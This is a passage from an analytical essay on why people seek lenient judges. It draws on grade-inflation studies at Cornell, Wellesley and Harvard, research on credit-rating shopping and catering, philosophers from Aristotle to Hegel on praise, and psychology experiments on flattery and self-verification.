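The first term is the course's leniency, and 2(1 − *M*) is its sensitivity to rank. The two add up to 1, so a more lenient course is less sensitive to rank. For example, suppose a student moves from a strict course with a median of 5/8 to a lenient one with a median of 7/8 and keeps the same rank. The bottom student gains 0.5 and the middle student gains 0.25. The top student gains nothing, and so can choose the more interesting course without losing anything.

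Average grades can rise in this way without any teacher becoming more generous. In the model, students who know nothing about grading split evenly between the two courses and earn an average of 0.75. Once they all know, 65% choose the lenient course and the average rises to 0.79.

It is less certain how much of Cornell's grade inflation came from course choice. Bar and Zussman's simulation, which they call crude, raised the average grade by 0.02 points, from 3.25 to 3.27. The real average rose by about 0.20 between 1990 and 2004. Stronger students explain some of that rise, including about a third of the rise after 2000. The 2009 paper attributes "a significant share of the acceleration in grade inflation" to course choice, as quoted by Conversable Economist (2014), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published it. The two findings are compatible because the acceleration after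 1998 was only part of the rise.

Students who did not look for lenient courses also lost out. Bar and Zussman ranked each graduating class of economics majors twice, once by ordinary grade average and once after adjusting for the average grade in each course. By their measure, the two rankings disagreed more than three times as much for students who had access to median grades online throughout their studies as for those who never did.

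Cornell eventually printed medians on transcripts, but stopped 15 years after the practice began, according to a headline linked in NeuroDojo (2024), a personal blog. The blog blames the published averages for sending students to easy courses. That criticism fits the online list better than the transcripts, because students need to see the medians before they choose a course. Medians on a transcript let employers discount an easy A. Bar and Zussman had thought that adding medians to transcripts might weaken or even reverse the effect they found.

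### What happens when a judge becomes stricter

The Cornell study followed students as they learned which courses were lenient. At Wellesley, the grading changed instead. In 2004 the college ruled that the average grade in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students should not exceed 3.33, a B+. Most science departments and economics already complied, so only the more generous departments had to grade more strictly.

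*The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) compares the two groups of departments before and after the rule. In the departments that had to tighten, grades fell by about 0.17 points relative to the others, and students' chance of getting a straight A fell by 14 percentage points, from about 29%. Enrolment in the affected courses fell by 18.6% relative to the other departments, and the number of students majoring in these subjects fell by about 30%. Enrolment in advanced courses, which the rule did not cover, showed no such fall, so a general drift away from these departments is unlikely to explain the results.

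These percentages somewhat exaggerate how many students left, because a student who switches from sociology to economics lowers one group's number and raises the other's, and the comparison counts both changes. The students also may not have been looking for an easier judge. A lower grade can make someone think they have little talent for a subject, which would be a reason to leave it even if every department graded alike.

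At Wellesley, the students with the lowest scores on a verbal test or a quantitative reasoning test lost about 0.3 grade points, nearly twice the average, as one would expect if compressed grades had been hiding differences between students. Yet Butcher and her colleagues found no sign that weaker students were more likely than stronger ones to avoid the stricter departments, in contrast to the finding at Cornell.

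At both colleges, grades could affect jobs, fellowships and places at graduate school, so even students who did not care what a professor thought of them had a reason to prefer a lenient course. The studies show that people choose easier judges when a verdict is valuable, but they cannot show how much of that preference came from the pleasure of getting an A and how much from its practical benefits.

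Harvard has recently tried to limit students' ability to choose easier graders. According to CBS News' *Harvard faculty votes to limit number of A's awarded*, the faculty voted 458 to 201 to cap A grades at 20% of each class plus four, starting in autumn 2027. They rejected a proposal to let courses opt out, which would have given students a list of courses where they could find an easy A. But because of the four extra As, a class of ten can have six, while a class of a hundred can have only 24, so a student who wants an A may still benefit from choosing small classes.

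The faculty also agreed to award internal honours by average percentile rank instead of grade average, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades*. This removes the advantage of choosing a lenient grader, because giving everyone generous marks doesn't change their ranking. But it gives students a new reason to look for weaker classmates.

Teachers have their own reasons to be lenient. At Wellesley, students' ratings of their professors fell by 0.11 on a four-point scale in the departments that had to grade more strictly, and colleges use such ratings in decisions about promotion. A professor who grades strictly when others do not may lose students and good reviews. In Harvard FAS's *FAS Faculty Meeting (March 3, 2026)* (2026), a supporter of the cap argued that junior faculty, women and minorities best understood the disadvantages of tightening grades on their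 own, and that a common rule would bind everyone equally.

Whole colleges face the same difficulty. Princeton limited A-range grades to 35% in 2004. Global News reports that it dropped the limit a decade later, after critics said it hurt students competing for jobs and graduate school places.

Learning how colleagues grade may be enough to make a strict teacher more lenient. *Information and Inflation* examined Occidental College, a liberal arts college that began telling its instructors the average grades across campus. Grades then rose by 0.08 points more in courses that had been below the average than in courses that had been above it. The teachers may have wanted to keep their students happy, or they may have decided that their standards were out of line.

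### Shopping and catering in credit ratings

Credit rating agencies have an even stronger reason to please the people they judge, because those people pay them. A bank or company that wants to sell a bond asks an agency to rate how likely the bond is to default, and a top rating of AAA makes it easier to sell. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) describes a market in which the agency typically received its fee only if the seller let it publish the rating. A seller who disliked a rating could leave it unpublished and ask another agency.

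This practice is called rating shopping, and it can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest, because sellers can choose a rating that is too high by chance. Bolton and colleagues summarise Skreta and Veldkamp's (2009) model of such a case as showing that noisier ratings give sellers more opportunity to take advantage of naive buyers. If three honest agencies make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the most favourable rating is about 0.85 too high on average, and doubling the standard deviation doubles this bias.

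Bolton and colleagues' own model also allows agencies to be dishonest. An agency gets an imperfect signal of whether an investment is good or bad, and chooses what to report. Naive buyers take the report at face value, while sophisticated buyers work out what the agency and the seller stand to gain. Agencies inflate their ratings more when there are more naive buyers, or when they have less to lose from a damaged reputation if caught. The model therefore predicts more inflated ratings in a boom, when buyers are less careful.

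The model also implies that two agencies can serve buyers worse than one, even if both follow the same rating policy. A second opinion gives buyers more information, but it also gives the seller another chance at a good rating, and a naive buyer will see only the favourable one.

Bolton and colleagues propose that sellers should pay before they learn the rating, and that agencies should have to publish every rating. Paying in advance removes an agency's immediate reason to flatter, and publication stops the seller from hiding bad ratings. But they warn that such rules could weaken an agency's incentive to investigate carefully, because it gets paid whatever it finds.

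Rating catering is when a judge relaxes its standards to win or keep clients. Shopping changes which judge's verdict counts, whereas catering raises the judges' leniency *b*. It resembles cultivating a critic with coffee and compliments, except that the client need not do anything, because the possibility that the client will leave is enough to soften the judge. Eric Kolchinsky, a former manager at the rating agency Moody's, told the official inquiry into the 2007–2009 financial crisis that he had been able to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

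In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) tried to tell the two apart by studying collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO is a pool of loans and other debts divided into slices, called tranches, with holders of the safest tranche paid first. If agencies are honest and sellers merely shop, a tranche rated AAA by both Moody's and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) should be safer than one rated AAA by only one of them, because the second agency may have been unwilling to give the single-rated tranche an AAA.

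Investors seem to have reasoned this way, since they paid more for tranches with two ratings. But those tranches defaulted more often than tranches with only one. This is hard to explain if sellers were shopping among honest agencies, but easier if the second agency had lowered its standards to match the first. Tranches with a single rating were fairly rare, and may have differed from the rest in ways the statistical controls missed.

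The agencies' own calculations provide more direct evidence. Griffin and colleagues had the assumptions that each agency fed into its model for 716 CDOs, so they could calculate how large an AAA tranche each model would allow. When Moody's model allowed 10% more than S&P's, S&P tended to grant about 7% more than its own model supported. When S&P made the more lenient assumptions, Moody's also moved towards S&P, but by about half as much.

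The agencies later downgraded the CDOs with the largest upward adjustments more than the others. If the agencies had made those adjustments because they knew something their models left out, these CDOs should have done well. Catering therefore seems to explain the ratings better than shopping alone, but it also depends on shopping, because an agency that is sure of keeping its clients has little reason to cater to them. When judges lower their standards in advance, few clients need to leave, so a count of the clients who switch can badly understate how much clients gain from being free to switch.

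An earlier study, *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) by Benmelech and Dlugosz, points towards shopping. It found that tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if sellers had kept the best rating and dropped the rest. Griffin and colleagues, who followed ratings until June 2010, note that the earlier study examined the assets inside CDOs rather than the CDO tranches themselves, and that its data ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades. Shopping may well have inflated some ratings, but Benmelech and Dlugosz also report that more than 80% of their tranches had ratings from two or three agencies, which left less opportunity for it.

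Companies have a similar opportunity with their auditors, the accountants who check a company's books and give a formal opinion on them. A company that expects its auditor to question whether it can stay in business may look for a more accommodating one, and an auditor who fears losing the client may soften the opinion to keep it. To test whether switching works, researchers need to compare the new auditor's opinion with the one the company would have received if it had stayed, which they can only estimate. Counting good opinions after a switch would be a poor test, because companies in trouble are the most likely to switch and many of them will get a bad opinion from any competent auditor.

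## Whether easily won praise counts for less

A bond seller can profit from an AAA rating without respecting the agency that gave it. Praise wanted for its own sake may work differently. The employee who shows every draft to the kind colleague may start to think the colleague would like anything, and then will enjoy the compliments less. If that happens reliably, people who want approval have a reason to stay with demanding judges, and fewer should drift towards soft ones.

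To state the objection exactly, multiply the approval by the regard one has for the person giving it:

value = regard × approval.

In this example, the value of praise is the employee's regard for the person giving it multiplied by that person's approval, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The employee's regard for an admired critic is 0.9, so the critic's approval of 0.5 for a draft is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A flatterer, whom the employee regards at 0.4, gives the same draft an approval of 1, which is worth 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. The critic's praise is worth slightly more, even though the critic's approval is half the flatterer's.

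The critic wins because the employee's regard for the critic is 2.25 times their regard for the flatterer, while the flatterer is only twice as generous. A wider gap in generosity would require a steeper discount. In the earlier comparison of a strict judge with a soft one, the soft judge's praise would have to count for about a sixth as much as the strict judge's. The objection therefore holds only if easy praise counts for so much less that quantity cannot make up the difference.

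### Praise as evidence

People want praise partly as evidence that they deserve it, and praise from a judge who praises everyone is poor evidence. Aristotle makes a similar point in the *Nicomachean Ethics* while arguing that honour cannot be the chief good in life, since it depends on the people who give it. He observes that people want to be honoured for their virtue by those who know them and have practical wisdom, and infers that they are seeking assurance of their own goodness.

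A later book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* gives other motives for seeking honour. Most people like flattery because a flatterer seems to offer plenty of affection, which feels much like honour. Many enjoy honour from the powerful because they hope for favours later. Others want it from good people who know them, to confirm what they already believe about themselves. A soft judge can supply affection as well as anyone, and favours too if powerful, but their praise does less to confirm a person's opinion of themselves.

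How much easily won praise loses as evidence depends on what makes it easy to win. Suppose Ines is warm and attentive (*b* = 4, *s* = 1), while Viktor is cold and careless (*b* = 1, *s* = 0.25). An employee who knows their habits can work back from a verdict to the quality of the draft. An approval of 6 from Ines points to a poor draft, with a quality of 2, while a 3 from Viktor points to a good one, with a quality of 8. Viktor's verdict is less reliable, though, because a random error of 1 in his approval shifts the estimate of quality by 4, compared with 1 for Ines. A lenient judge can therefore give excellent assurance to someone who allows for the leniency, but praise that hardly varies with the work is no longer evidence of its quality.

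In *Of the love of fame*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume suggests why some praise counts for less. Other people's opinions affect us partly through sympathy, meaning that we catch their feelings, so an admirer's pleasure in us becomes our own. Their opinions also have authority, because we treat a person's judgement as a kind of argument for what they believe. A fool's praise can still please us through sympathy, but it has little authority. Hume concludes that the love of fame is not an original instinct, since an instinct would make all praise equally welcome. This doesn't follow, because an innate drive could itself give some people's opinions more weight, as Byrnes's does with "friends and idols".

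Hume also discusses cases that seem to count against him. A man who despises the crowd may still enjoy popular fame, which Hume explains by saying that numbers give the crowd weight and authority. The formula can represent this if the values add up. If ten admirers each give full approval and one's regard for each is 0.05, their praise is worth 0.5 in total, slightly more than the admired critic's. Plagiarists are a harder case, because they enjoy praise they know they do not deserve. Hume calls this a kind of castle-building, in which other people's belief helps sustain a fantasy.

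In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Smith is harsher about such people. He distinguishes the love of praise from the love of praiseworthiness, which is the desire to deserve praise even if nobody gives it. He thinks a woman who wears make-up should get little pleasure from compliments on her complexion, since they can only remind her how people would react to her real one. He says that a wise person always rejects undeserved praise, and that only the weakest and most superficial people can take much delight in it.

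Yet Smith also explains why people seek such praise. He imagines a man who has bribed all the judges in a lawsuit. Their unanimous verdict cannot assure him that he was in the right, but he bribed them because he also wanted to win. Similarly, Smith says, people value praise partly as proof of merit and partly for its own sake, so people well above the common level have sometimes sought it by very unfair means. On this view, most people discount easily won praise only partly. The formula therefore uses a regard of 0.4 for the flatterer instead of zero.

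High regard for a critic also makes their criticism more painful. Suppose approval can fall below zero and the critic gives the draft −0.5. With a regard of 0.9 for the critic, that verdict is worth −0.45, while the same verdict from the flatterer would be worth only −0.20. Hume observes that contempt hurts most when it comes from people whose judgement we value, and Smith adds that pain is almost always sharper than the corresponding pleasure. Smith reports that the playwright Racine used to tell his son that the most paltry criticism had always hurt him more than the highest praise had pleased him. So someone who expects a bad verdict has most reason to avoid the judges whose praise they would value most.

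Hume describes a similar case, in which men of good family who have lost their money often leave home and take menial work among strangers. The strangers may look down on them too, but contempt hurts most when it comes from people who are both relatives and neighbours, and after the move their neighbours are no longer their relatives. The strangers also don't know how far they have fallen. The men gain no approval by moving, and the strangers attract them partly because their disapproval matters less.

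### Praise from people one looks down on

Hegel's *Master and Servant*, a passage from *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), is the most famous account of approval that loses its value because of how someone obtained it. Hegel thinks that a self-conscious being needs another to recognise it as free and independent. When two meet, they fight to the death to prove their independence. If one kills the other, the winner has nobody left to recognise it, but if one gives in out of fear, the winner becomes a master and gets both recognition and labour.

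The master still lacks full recognition, which has to be mutual. Because the master does not recognise the servant as an equal, the recognition the servant gives is "one sided and unequal". It comes from a dependent person, when the master wanted it from an independent one. In terms of the formula, power has raised approval to 1 and lowered regard towards 0. A leader surrounded by flunkies is in a milder version of the same position.

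Saunders (2025), in *What's Wrong with the Master?*, quotes a modern example from the philosopher Robert Brandom, in which a celebrity despises the fans their fame depends on and finds it hard to get self-respect from "a mirror of morons". The standing that fans confer is worthless if their judgement is worthless.

Saunders doubts that this argument defeats the master, partly because it works only on a master who wants recognition from an equal. He cites Frantz Fanon, who wrote that the slave-owner he had in mind laughs at the slave's consciousness and wants work, not recognition. Similarly, a chief executive who keeps flatterers for their obedience loses nothing if their praise is hollow.

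Masters can also recognise one another. Saunders takes this point from the philosopher Allen Wood, who imagined a privileged caste whose members treat each other as persons and everyone else as nonpersons. Brandom's celebrity could likewise befriend another celebrity, and the two could scorn the masses together. Saunders concludes that mastery is wrong because it is domination, whether or not it defeats itself. People who seek approval could avoid the discount on easily won praise in the same way as Wood's caste, by finding peers they respect who are also easy to please.

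Brennan and Pettit argue in *The Economy of Esteem* that nobody can buy another person's good opinion. A bribe can buy a compliment, but it doesn't change what the person giving the compliment thinks. Someone who wants esteem can still look for people who already think well of them, and those people's esteem is sincere.

In a related article, *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet* (2004), Brennan and Pettit say that esteem is a stronger incentive when somebody is more likely to be watching and when the audience is larger or better. A good audience pays attention, can tell good work from bad, can speak for a person convincingly to others and is itself esteemed in the relevant field. The last two qualities give a further reason to prefer the demanding colleague, whose rare compliment may impress the rest of the office when the kind colleague's would not.

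Their discussion of secret societies shows how a small group can raise both regard and approval. One of their examples is the Apostles, a society of exceptionally clever Cambridge students that keeps its membership secret. Since outsiders don't know who belongs, members can earn esteem for belonging only from each other. New members learn from the invitation that people they admire care about their opinion, which flatters them and gives them further reason to think well of the group. Selection by ability may keep such a society's standards high, but members could flatter each other in the same way if their only talent were for mutual admiration.

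### When flattery raises regard

The reply to the objection is that praise can change the employee's regard for each judge, which has so far stayed fixed. If the flatterer's compliments raise the employee's regard for the flatterer from 0.4 to 0.5, the flattery is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.50, more than the critic's 0.45. A harsh verdict could also lower the employee's regard for the critic, and then smaller changes are enough. With the flatterer at 0.43 and the critic at 0.85, the flatterer still comes out ahead, by 0.43 to 0.425.

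People seem to think less of those who criticize them, so how much they respect an evaluator depends partly on the evaluation. Spencer (2014), in *The Effect of Evaluator Reputation on Feedback Acceptance*, a master's thesis in psychology, cites research in which people with high self-esteem protected it by questioning the credibility of whoever gave them negative feedback. She also cites studies in which people accepted feedback more readily when its source seemed credible, as the objection assumes.

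*Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996), the best-known summary of the evidence on flattery, combines the results of many earlier studies in a meta-analysis. Across these studies, ingratiation, which includes flattery, agreement and other attempts to make oneself liked, had a small positive effect on how people evaluated the ingratiator's performance and a significantly stronger effect on how much they liked the ingratiator. Both effects varied with the tactic, how transparent it was, and whether the person judging was the target or an onlooker.

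Gordon's findings support the reply well if regard follows liking, but only weakly if it follows respect for someone's ability, because the flattered person finds the flatterer charming but only slightly more competent. Even a performance rating is an imperfect guide, since it measures how well someone does a job, not how well they judge other people's work. In the worked example, though, the flatterer was close behind, so a small rise would be enough.

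Onlookers tend to see a motive in flattery, while its targets enjoy having their good opinion of themselves confirmed. The psychologist Vonk examined this difference in *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (2002). An onlooker who hears the kind colleague praise a weak report may think less of the colleague, as the objection predicts, but the employee who wrote the report has a reason to think the colleague perceptive. Plutarch described the same weakness in *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur*, his essay on telling flatterers from friends, where he called self-love a flatterer within us that willingly lets in another from outside.

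Flattery may affect even people who see through it. Chan and Sengupta (2010) studied compliments from marketers with an obvious ulterior motive. According to a summary in the blog post *Does insincere flattery work?*, people consciously discounted these compliments, but their first favourable reaction remained alongside the more sceptical one and had more influence on what followed. An employee might behave as though they regard a flatterer more highly than they sincerely report.

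Medical Economics describes an experiment of this kind, in which students read a flattering message from a store. They rated the store higher than one would expect of people who had seen through the message, both when they had little time to think and when asked a few days later. The effect was stronger in students who had criticised themselves and weaker in those who had practised self-affirmation. If that holds outside the laboratory, a painful session with the demanding colleague will make an employee especially open to a flatterer's praise.

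Someone can also enjoy flattery without believing it. The philosophers Eylon and Heyd compare flattery to lying, with an honest compliment as the counterpart of an honest assertion. They argue that people who enjoy a compliment they don't believe are pleased to be worth flattering, or to detect some honest admiration in the attempt. A manager may know that an employee is exaggerating and still like being important enough to exaggerate to. The manager would feel that pleasure even after losing all respect for the employee's judgement, so multiplying by regard for the flatterer would undervalue it.

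These experiments mostly measured what people thought of the flatterer. The reply also requires that people value the flatterer's next compliment more because their regard for the flatterer has risen. A direct test would give people praise or criticism from two judges, measure how much they respect each judge's opinion, and then measure how much a new compliment from each judge pleases them.

### Feedback from a known easy grader

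Spencer tested more directly whether people discount praise from an easy judge. She gave 113 students a task that supposedly measured social awareness, in which they wrote stories about the people in three ambiguous photographs. While pretending to send off the answers, an assistant lowered her voice and told each student either that the evaluator was really easy and had given everyone so far a very good evaluation, or that she was really harsh and had given everyone a bad one. Each student then received a score of 9.7 or 4.3 out of 10, supposedly from the evaluator but assigned at random by Spencer, and rated their own social awareness.

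Students who treated the scores as evidence should have been less impressed by a 9.7 from the easy evaluator than by one from the harsh evaluator. They should also have taken a 4.3 more seriously when it came from the easy evaluator, since even a generous judge had found them lacking. Spencer predicted both effects. The students' self-ratings on a ten-point scale, adjusted for their earlier ratings, were as follows.

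| | Easy evaluator | Harsh evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| After a score of 9.7 | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| After a score of 4.3 | 6.4 | 6.8 |

The bottom row fits the prediction, but the top row goes against it. Students seem to have taken the easy evaluator more seriously whichever score she gave. One of Spencer's explanations is a halo effect, in which an evaluator known to be generous also seems likeable and trustworthy. If Spencer is right, a reputation for leniency can itself raise people's regard for an evaluator.

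However, neither difference in the table was statistically reliable by itself, the combined pattern was borderline (*p* = .05), and Spencer accepts that it may be due to chance. The assistant's remark also had only a moderate effect on how easy the evaluators seemed. Students rated the easy one 6.6 and the harsh one 4.7 on a ten-point scale from hard to easy. The study measured what students believed about themselves, not how much they enjoyed the praise. It does not support the idea that people heavily discount an easy judge's praise, but it is too small to rule that out.

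### Judges in the imagination

Smith thinks we have a better protection against worthless praise than our opinion of whoever gives it. We can imagine an impartial spectator of our own conduct, whom Smith also calls "the man within the breast" and compares to a court of appeal. Other people judge us first, but we can appeal their verdict to this spectator, who knows what we did and why. When a crowd applauds us for something we did not do, the spectator can humble our pride at once.

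An imagined judge of this kind is hard to replace. The employee can avoid the demanding colleague and hide from the kind one that a figure in the report is a guess, but they can't escape their own conscience, because they know it is a guess. Smith describes unsuspected criminals who confessed because they could not bear how they would look to someone who knew the truth. They gave up an ignorant audience for one that would condemn them, the reverse of audience selection. But criminals who live comfortably with their secret don't confess, so nobody hears about them, and stories like Smith's may make conscience look stronger than it is.

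Smith's own examples also show that the imagined judge can be easy to please. He describes a liar who entertains his companions with stories of adventures that never happened. The liar pictures himself as his deceived companions see him and admires the result, so his imagined judge doesn't know the facts either.

Real people can also shake the imagined judge. Smith says that when everybody condemns an innocent person loudly enough, the judge still finds in their favour, but "with fear and hesitation". He thinks undeserved applause has less power over a sensible person. Yet Hume observes that even people of great judgement find it hard to follow their own reason against the opinion of their friends and daily companions. If so, years among admirers could make someone's imagined judge more lenient, just as a hostile crowd can make it hesitant, but more slowly and without any distress to warn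 them.

How much people trust their own judgment of their work may depend on the kind of work. Smith says that mathematicians can be certain of their results and often don't care how the public receives them, while a young poet can hardly ever be sure that a poem is good. Poets therefore care more about what others think, and Smith accuses them of forming cabals to praise their own members and run down their rivals. He says Racine and Boileau led one in France, and Addison led another in England to keep down Pope's reputation. His evidence is a handful of famous writers and two mathematicians he knew personally, but it suggests that audience selection should be most tempting where quality is hardest to check, because people there most need reassurance and can't easily supply it themselves.

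Even a strict imagined judge cannot fully replace a real one, because people can imagine objections only to faults they are able to notice themselves. The demanding colleague might know that the report relies on last year's prices. The employee can catch a lazy paragraph by imagining that colleague's reaction, but cannot learn the new prices that way.

If Byrnes is right that learned desires fade when they stop predicting reward, an imagined critic whom no real critic ever agrees with might also gradually lose its influence. It is unclear how long a dead or fictional idol could keep influencing someone if everyone around that person admired something else. People can also change their imagined judge without any search or awkward conversation, and nobody else can see them do it. The employee could apply the bad-work test by asking when the imagined reader last disliked something the employee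 was pleased with.

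## Whose judgement people seek and whose they avoid

Some people choose a judge who thinks poorly of them over one who thinks well of them, so a wish for approval can't fully explain whose judgement people seek. In a 1992 study, Swann, a psychologist at the University of Texas, and two colleagues asked people whether they would rather meet an evaluator with a favourable impression of them or one with an unfavourable impression. People who thought well of themselves tended to choose the favourable evaluator, but people who thought poorly of themselves tended to choose the unfavourable one.

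Swann explains this by self-verification, the tendency of people to seek feedback that confirms their view of themselves, even when it is negative. People use their view of themselves to predict how others will treat them and to decide how to behave, so praise that contradicts this view can unsettle them. This tendency is the strongest evidence against the idea that wanting approval leads people to the judges who are easiest to please.

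### Choosing an unfavourable judge

The participants thought aloud into a tape recorder as they chose an evaluator. *The Saboteur Within* (Ashokkumar and Swann, 2020) quotes one who liked the favourable evaluation but said the other evaluator "seems to know more about me". *The Trouble with Change* (Swann, 1997) counts more than a dozen replications in different laboratories. Swann does not think these people are masochists, because they are torn about criticism and do not enjoy it.

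In *Self-Verification in Clinical Depression*, Giesler, Josephs and Swann (1996) tested 73 people, 28 of whom an interviewer had diagnosed with major depression. The participants filled in questionnaires and believed that two graduate students were each writing a personality profile from their answers. They read a flattering summary of one profile and an unflattering summary of the other, then chose which full profile to see. Everyone read the same two summaries.

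| Group | Chose the unflattering profile | Accuracy of flattering summary (1 to 11) | Accuracy of unflattering summary (1 to 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High self-esteem (20 people) | 25% | 9.7 | 2.5 |
| Low self-esteem (25 people) | 64% | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Depressed (28 people) | 82% | 5.7 | 7.9 |

The accuracy columns show the participants' own ratings, and their choices mostly matched those ratings. Eleven people with low self-esteem thought the unflattering summary was more accurate, and all of them chose that profile. Of the eleven who thought the flattering summary was more accurate, eight chose the flattering profile. But the participants were choosing something to read, which commits a person to much less than choosing a colleague or a friend.

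Even people who choose unfavourable judges would often rather hear about something they are good at. When Giesler and colleagues asked people which of five attributes, such as intellectual ability and social skill, they wanted feedback on, all three groups tended to put their better attributes first. Swann, Pelham and Krull (1989), in *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?*, found the same among female students. Half ranked their best attribute first, and only 5% ranked their worst first. But when these students had to choose questions about their worst attribute, they mostly chose ones about its faults. Similarly, an employee who is bad at statistics might avoid showing anyone the statistical sections of a report, but want an honest reader once somebody has to check them.

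The preference for an unfavourable judge also seems to take some thought. In another experiment, Swann and his colleagues hurried some participants and made others rehearse a phone number while they chose an evaluator. People with negative self-views then became more likely to choose the favourable evaluator, but they changed their choice once they had time to think. Ashokkumar and Swann infer that praise attracts everyone at first, and that the attraction fades only when people compare the praise with what they believe about themselves.

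### How much praise people think they deserve

A small formula shows when self-verification would protect someone from easy praise. Let *a* be the approval a judge gives, *c* the approval the person thinks they deserve, and *k* how much they mind a mismatch. Then

value = *a* − *k*·|*a* − *c*|.

Suppose an employee thinks a report deserves 3, a critic gives it 3 and a flatterer gives it 8. The critic's verdict is worth 3 to the employee. If *k* is 2, the flatterer's verdict is worth 8 − 2 × 5 = −2, so the employee prefers the critic. If *k* is 0.5, it is worth 8 − 0.5 × 5 = 5.5, so the employee prefers the flatterer.

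An employee who thinks the report deserves 8 prefers the flatterer whatever the value of *k*, because the flatterer gives more approval and agrees with them. In this model people never want a judge who is harsher on them than they are on themselves. Self-verification limits how much praise people want, but only once the praise exceeds what they think they deserve.

Roughly 70% of people think well of themselves, according to Kwang and Swann's *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?* (2010). For these people, self-verification is usually one more reason to avoid a demanding judge, but it may also put them off extreme flattery. Kwang and Swann describe a study in which people with positive self-views were less intimate with spouses who viewed them either negatively or extremely positively.

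### When each motive is stronger

Most people think well of themselves, so when a study finds that people prefer praise, either motive could explain it. Kwang and Swann therefore limited their meta-analysis to studies that had measured participants' views of themselves. In these studies, the wish for praise appears as a general preference for favourable judgements, and self-verification appears as a stronger preference for them among people who think well of themselves than among those who think poorly of themselves. The table gives the average strength of each effect as a correlation, where 0 means no effect and 1 the strongest possible.

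| What the studies measured | Wish for praise | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts about feedback, such as how accurate it seems | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Feelings about feedback | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Which feedback or evaluator people sought | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Quality of relationships with a low risk of rejection | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Quality of relationships with a high risk of rejection | 0.31 | 0.08 |

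The row on seeking feedback bears most directly on audience selection. Kwang and Swann conclude that self-verification was slightly stronger there, but their test uses the 1,624 participants as the sample size, although the data points were the results of individual studies. The difference between the two effects had a standard deviation of 0.25 across the 19 studies, which gives a standard error of about 0.06. The average difference was only half that, 0.03, so the result is better described as a tie. The gaps for feelings and for relationships remain after the same correction, but the gap for thoughts does not.

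Within that row, people's ratings of how much they wanted each kind of feedback favoured praise over self-verification, by 0.41 to 0.27. When they had to choose one piece of feedback, they favoured self-verification, by 0.32 to 0.18. A survey that asks people how much they would like to hear praise could therefore overestimate how often they would choose it.

The risk of rejection greatly affects whose judgement people prefer. Kwang and Swann classed dating relationships as high-risk because a partner's criticism may mean that the relationship is about to end. They classed marriages as low-risk if the studies had asked about traits, such as intelligence, that matter less to the relationship than warmth or affection. According to Ashokkumar and Swann, people with negative self-views prefer admiring partners while dating, but are less committed to an admiring spouse once married. In one small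 laboratory study, which Kwang and Swann left out of their averages, participants' preference for evaluators who confirmed their self-views disappeared when they thought the unfavourable evaluator was likely to reject them.

Some people choose a judge who thinks poorly of them, but mainly when that judge is unlikely to leave. An employee with a low opinion of their own writing might trust a blunt friend of ten years but avoid a blunt new manager. Much of this evidence comes from Swann, who developed self-verification theory, and his collaborators, although other groups have found similar effects in marriages and in the laboratory.

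### Deciding that a critic is unreliable

People may also avoid a critic because the criticism seems wrong. *Self-verification and the perceived reliability of uncertain feedback sources* (Markant, 2025) shows how this could happen without any wish for comfort. In the model, a source is either reliable and always right, or unreliable and random. A person who receives feedback revises their beliefs about themselves and about the source at the same time.

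Suppose an employee is 90% sure of being a careful writer and thinks a new reader is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. A reliable reader would call the employee careful with a probability of 0.9, and an unreliable one with a probability of 0.5. If the reader calls the employee careful, the chance that the reader is reliable rises to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.25), or 64%. If the reader calls the employee careless, it falls to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.25), or 17%. For an employee who was only 60% sure, the estimate of the reader's reliability would change much less, to 55% or 44%.

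Markant tested the idea with 156 adults who wrote answers to interview questions and then saw four predictions about their personality, supposedly from an AI model. He made the predictions either agree with or contradict what the participants had said about themselves. Agreement about traits central to how people saw themselves, such as friendliness, made the source seem more reliable. Contradiction made it seem less reliable and left people less interested in hearing more.

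This reasoning is sensible if the person's original belief is sound. A careful writer should doubt a reader who calls them careless. But someone who wrongly believes they are careful will reason the same way and dismiss the readers who are right. People who are trying to be fair can therefore still think less of a critic after a harsh verdict, and they can keep an inflated opinion of themselves through a long search for honest advice.

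A critic's credentials can make people more willing to hear criticism. Markant reports that in a 2022 study by Szumowska and colleagues, when feedback came from a non-expert peer, people generally preferred it to confirm their view of themselves. They were more willing to look at feedback they expected to contradict that view when it came from an expert. In the model, an expert starts with a higher chance of being reliable, so they can contradict people more often before people stop listening.

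### A judge who stays silent about bad work

In the self-verification experiments, people had little to lose by choosing one judge over another. Castagnetti and Schmacker (2021), in *Protecting the Ego*, tested whether people would avoid the most informative source even when paid to choose it. They describe a student choosing between two supervisors who both praise good work, but only one of whom tells the student when the work is poor. The other supervisor's silence is also bad news, but the student can more easily ignore it.

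In the experiment, at Warwick University, 216 people took part in the sessions where they could choose their feedback. Everyone spent ten minutes on 20 puzzles from an intelligence test. In the IQ group, 110 people then estimated the chance that their score was in the top half of their session. The other 106, the control group, each saw a random number between 1 and 100 and estimated the chance that it was in the top half of a set of four. In both groups, accurate estimates gave people a better chance of winning £6, so they had the same financial reason to want good information.

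People received feedback as a coloured ball drawn from an urn. A green ball had a plus sign and a message that the person, or their number, was in the top half. A red ball had a minus sign and a message that the person or number was in the bottom half, and a grey ball had only three dots. Each source of feedback had two urns of ten balls, one for each half, and the computer drew from the urn for the true half. People could study the urns' contents before choosing a source. The published odds imply the following contents for four of the sources.

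| Source | Urn if the truth is "top half" | Urn if the truth is "bottom half" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 green, 2 red, 2 grey | 2 green, 6 red, 2 grey |
| B | 6 green, 4 grey | 2 green, 8 grey |
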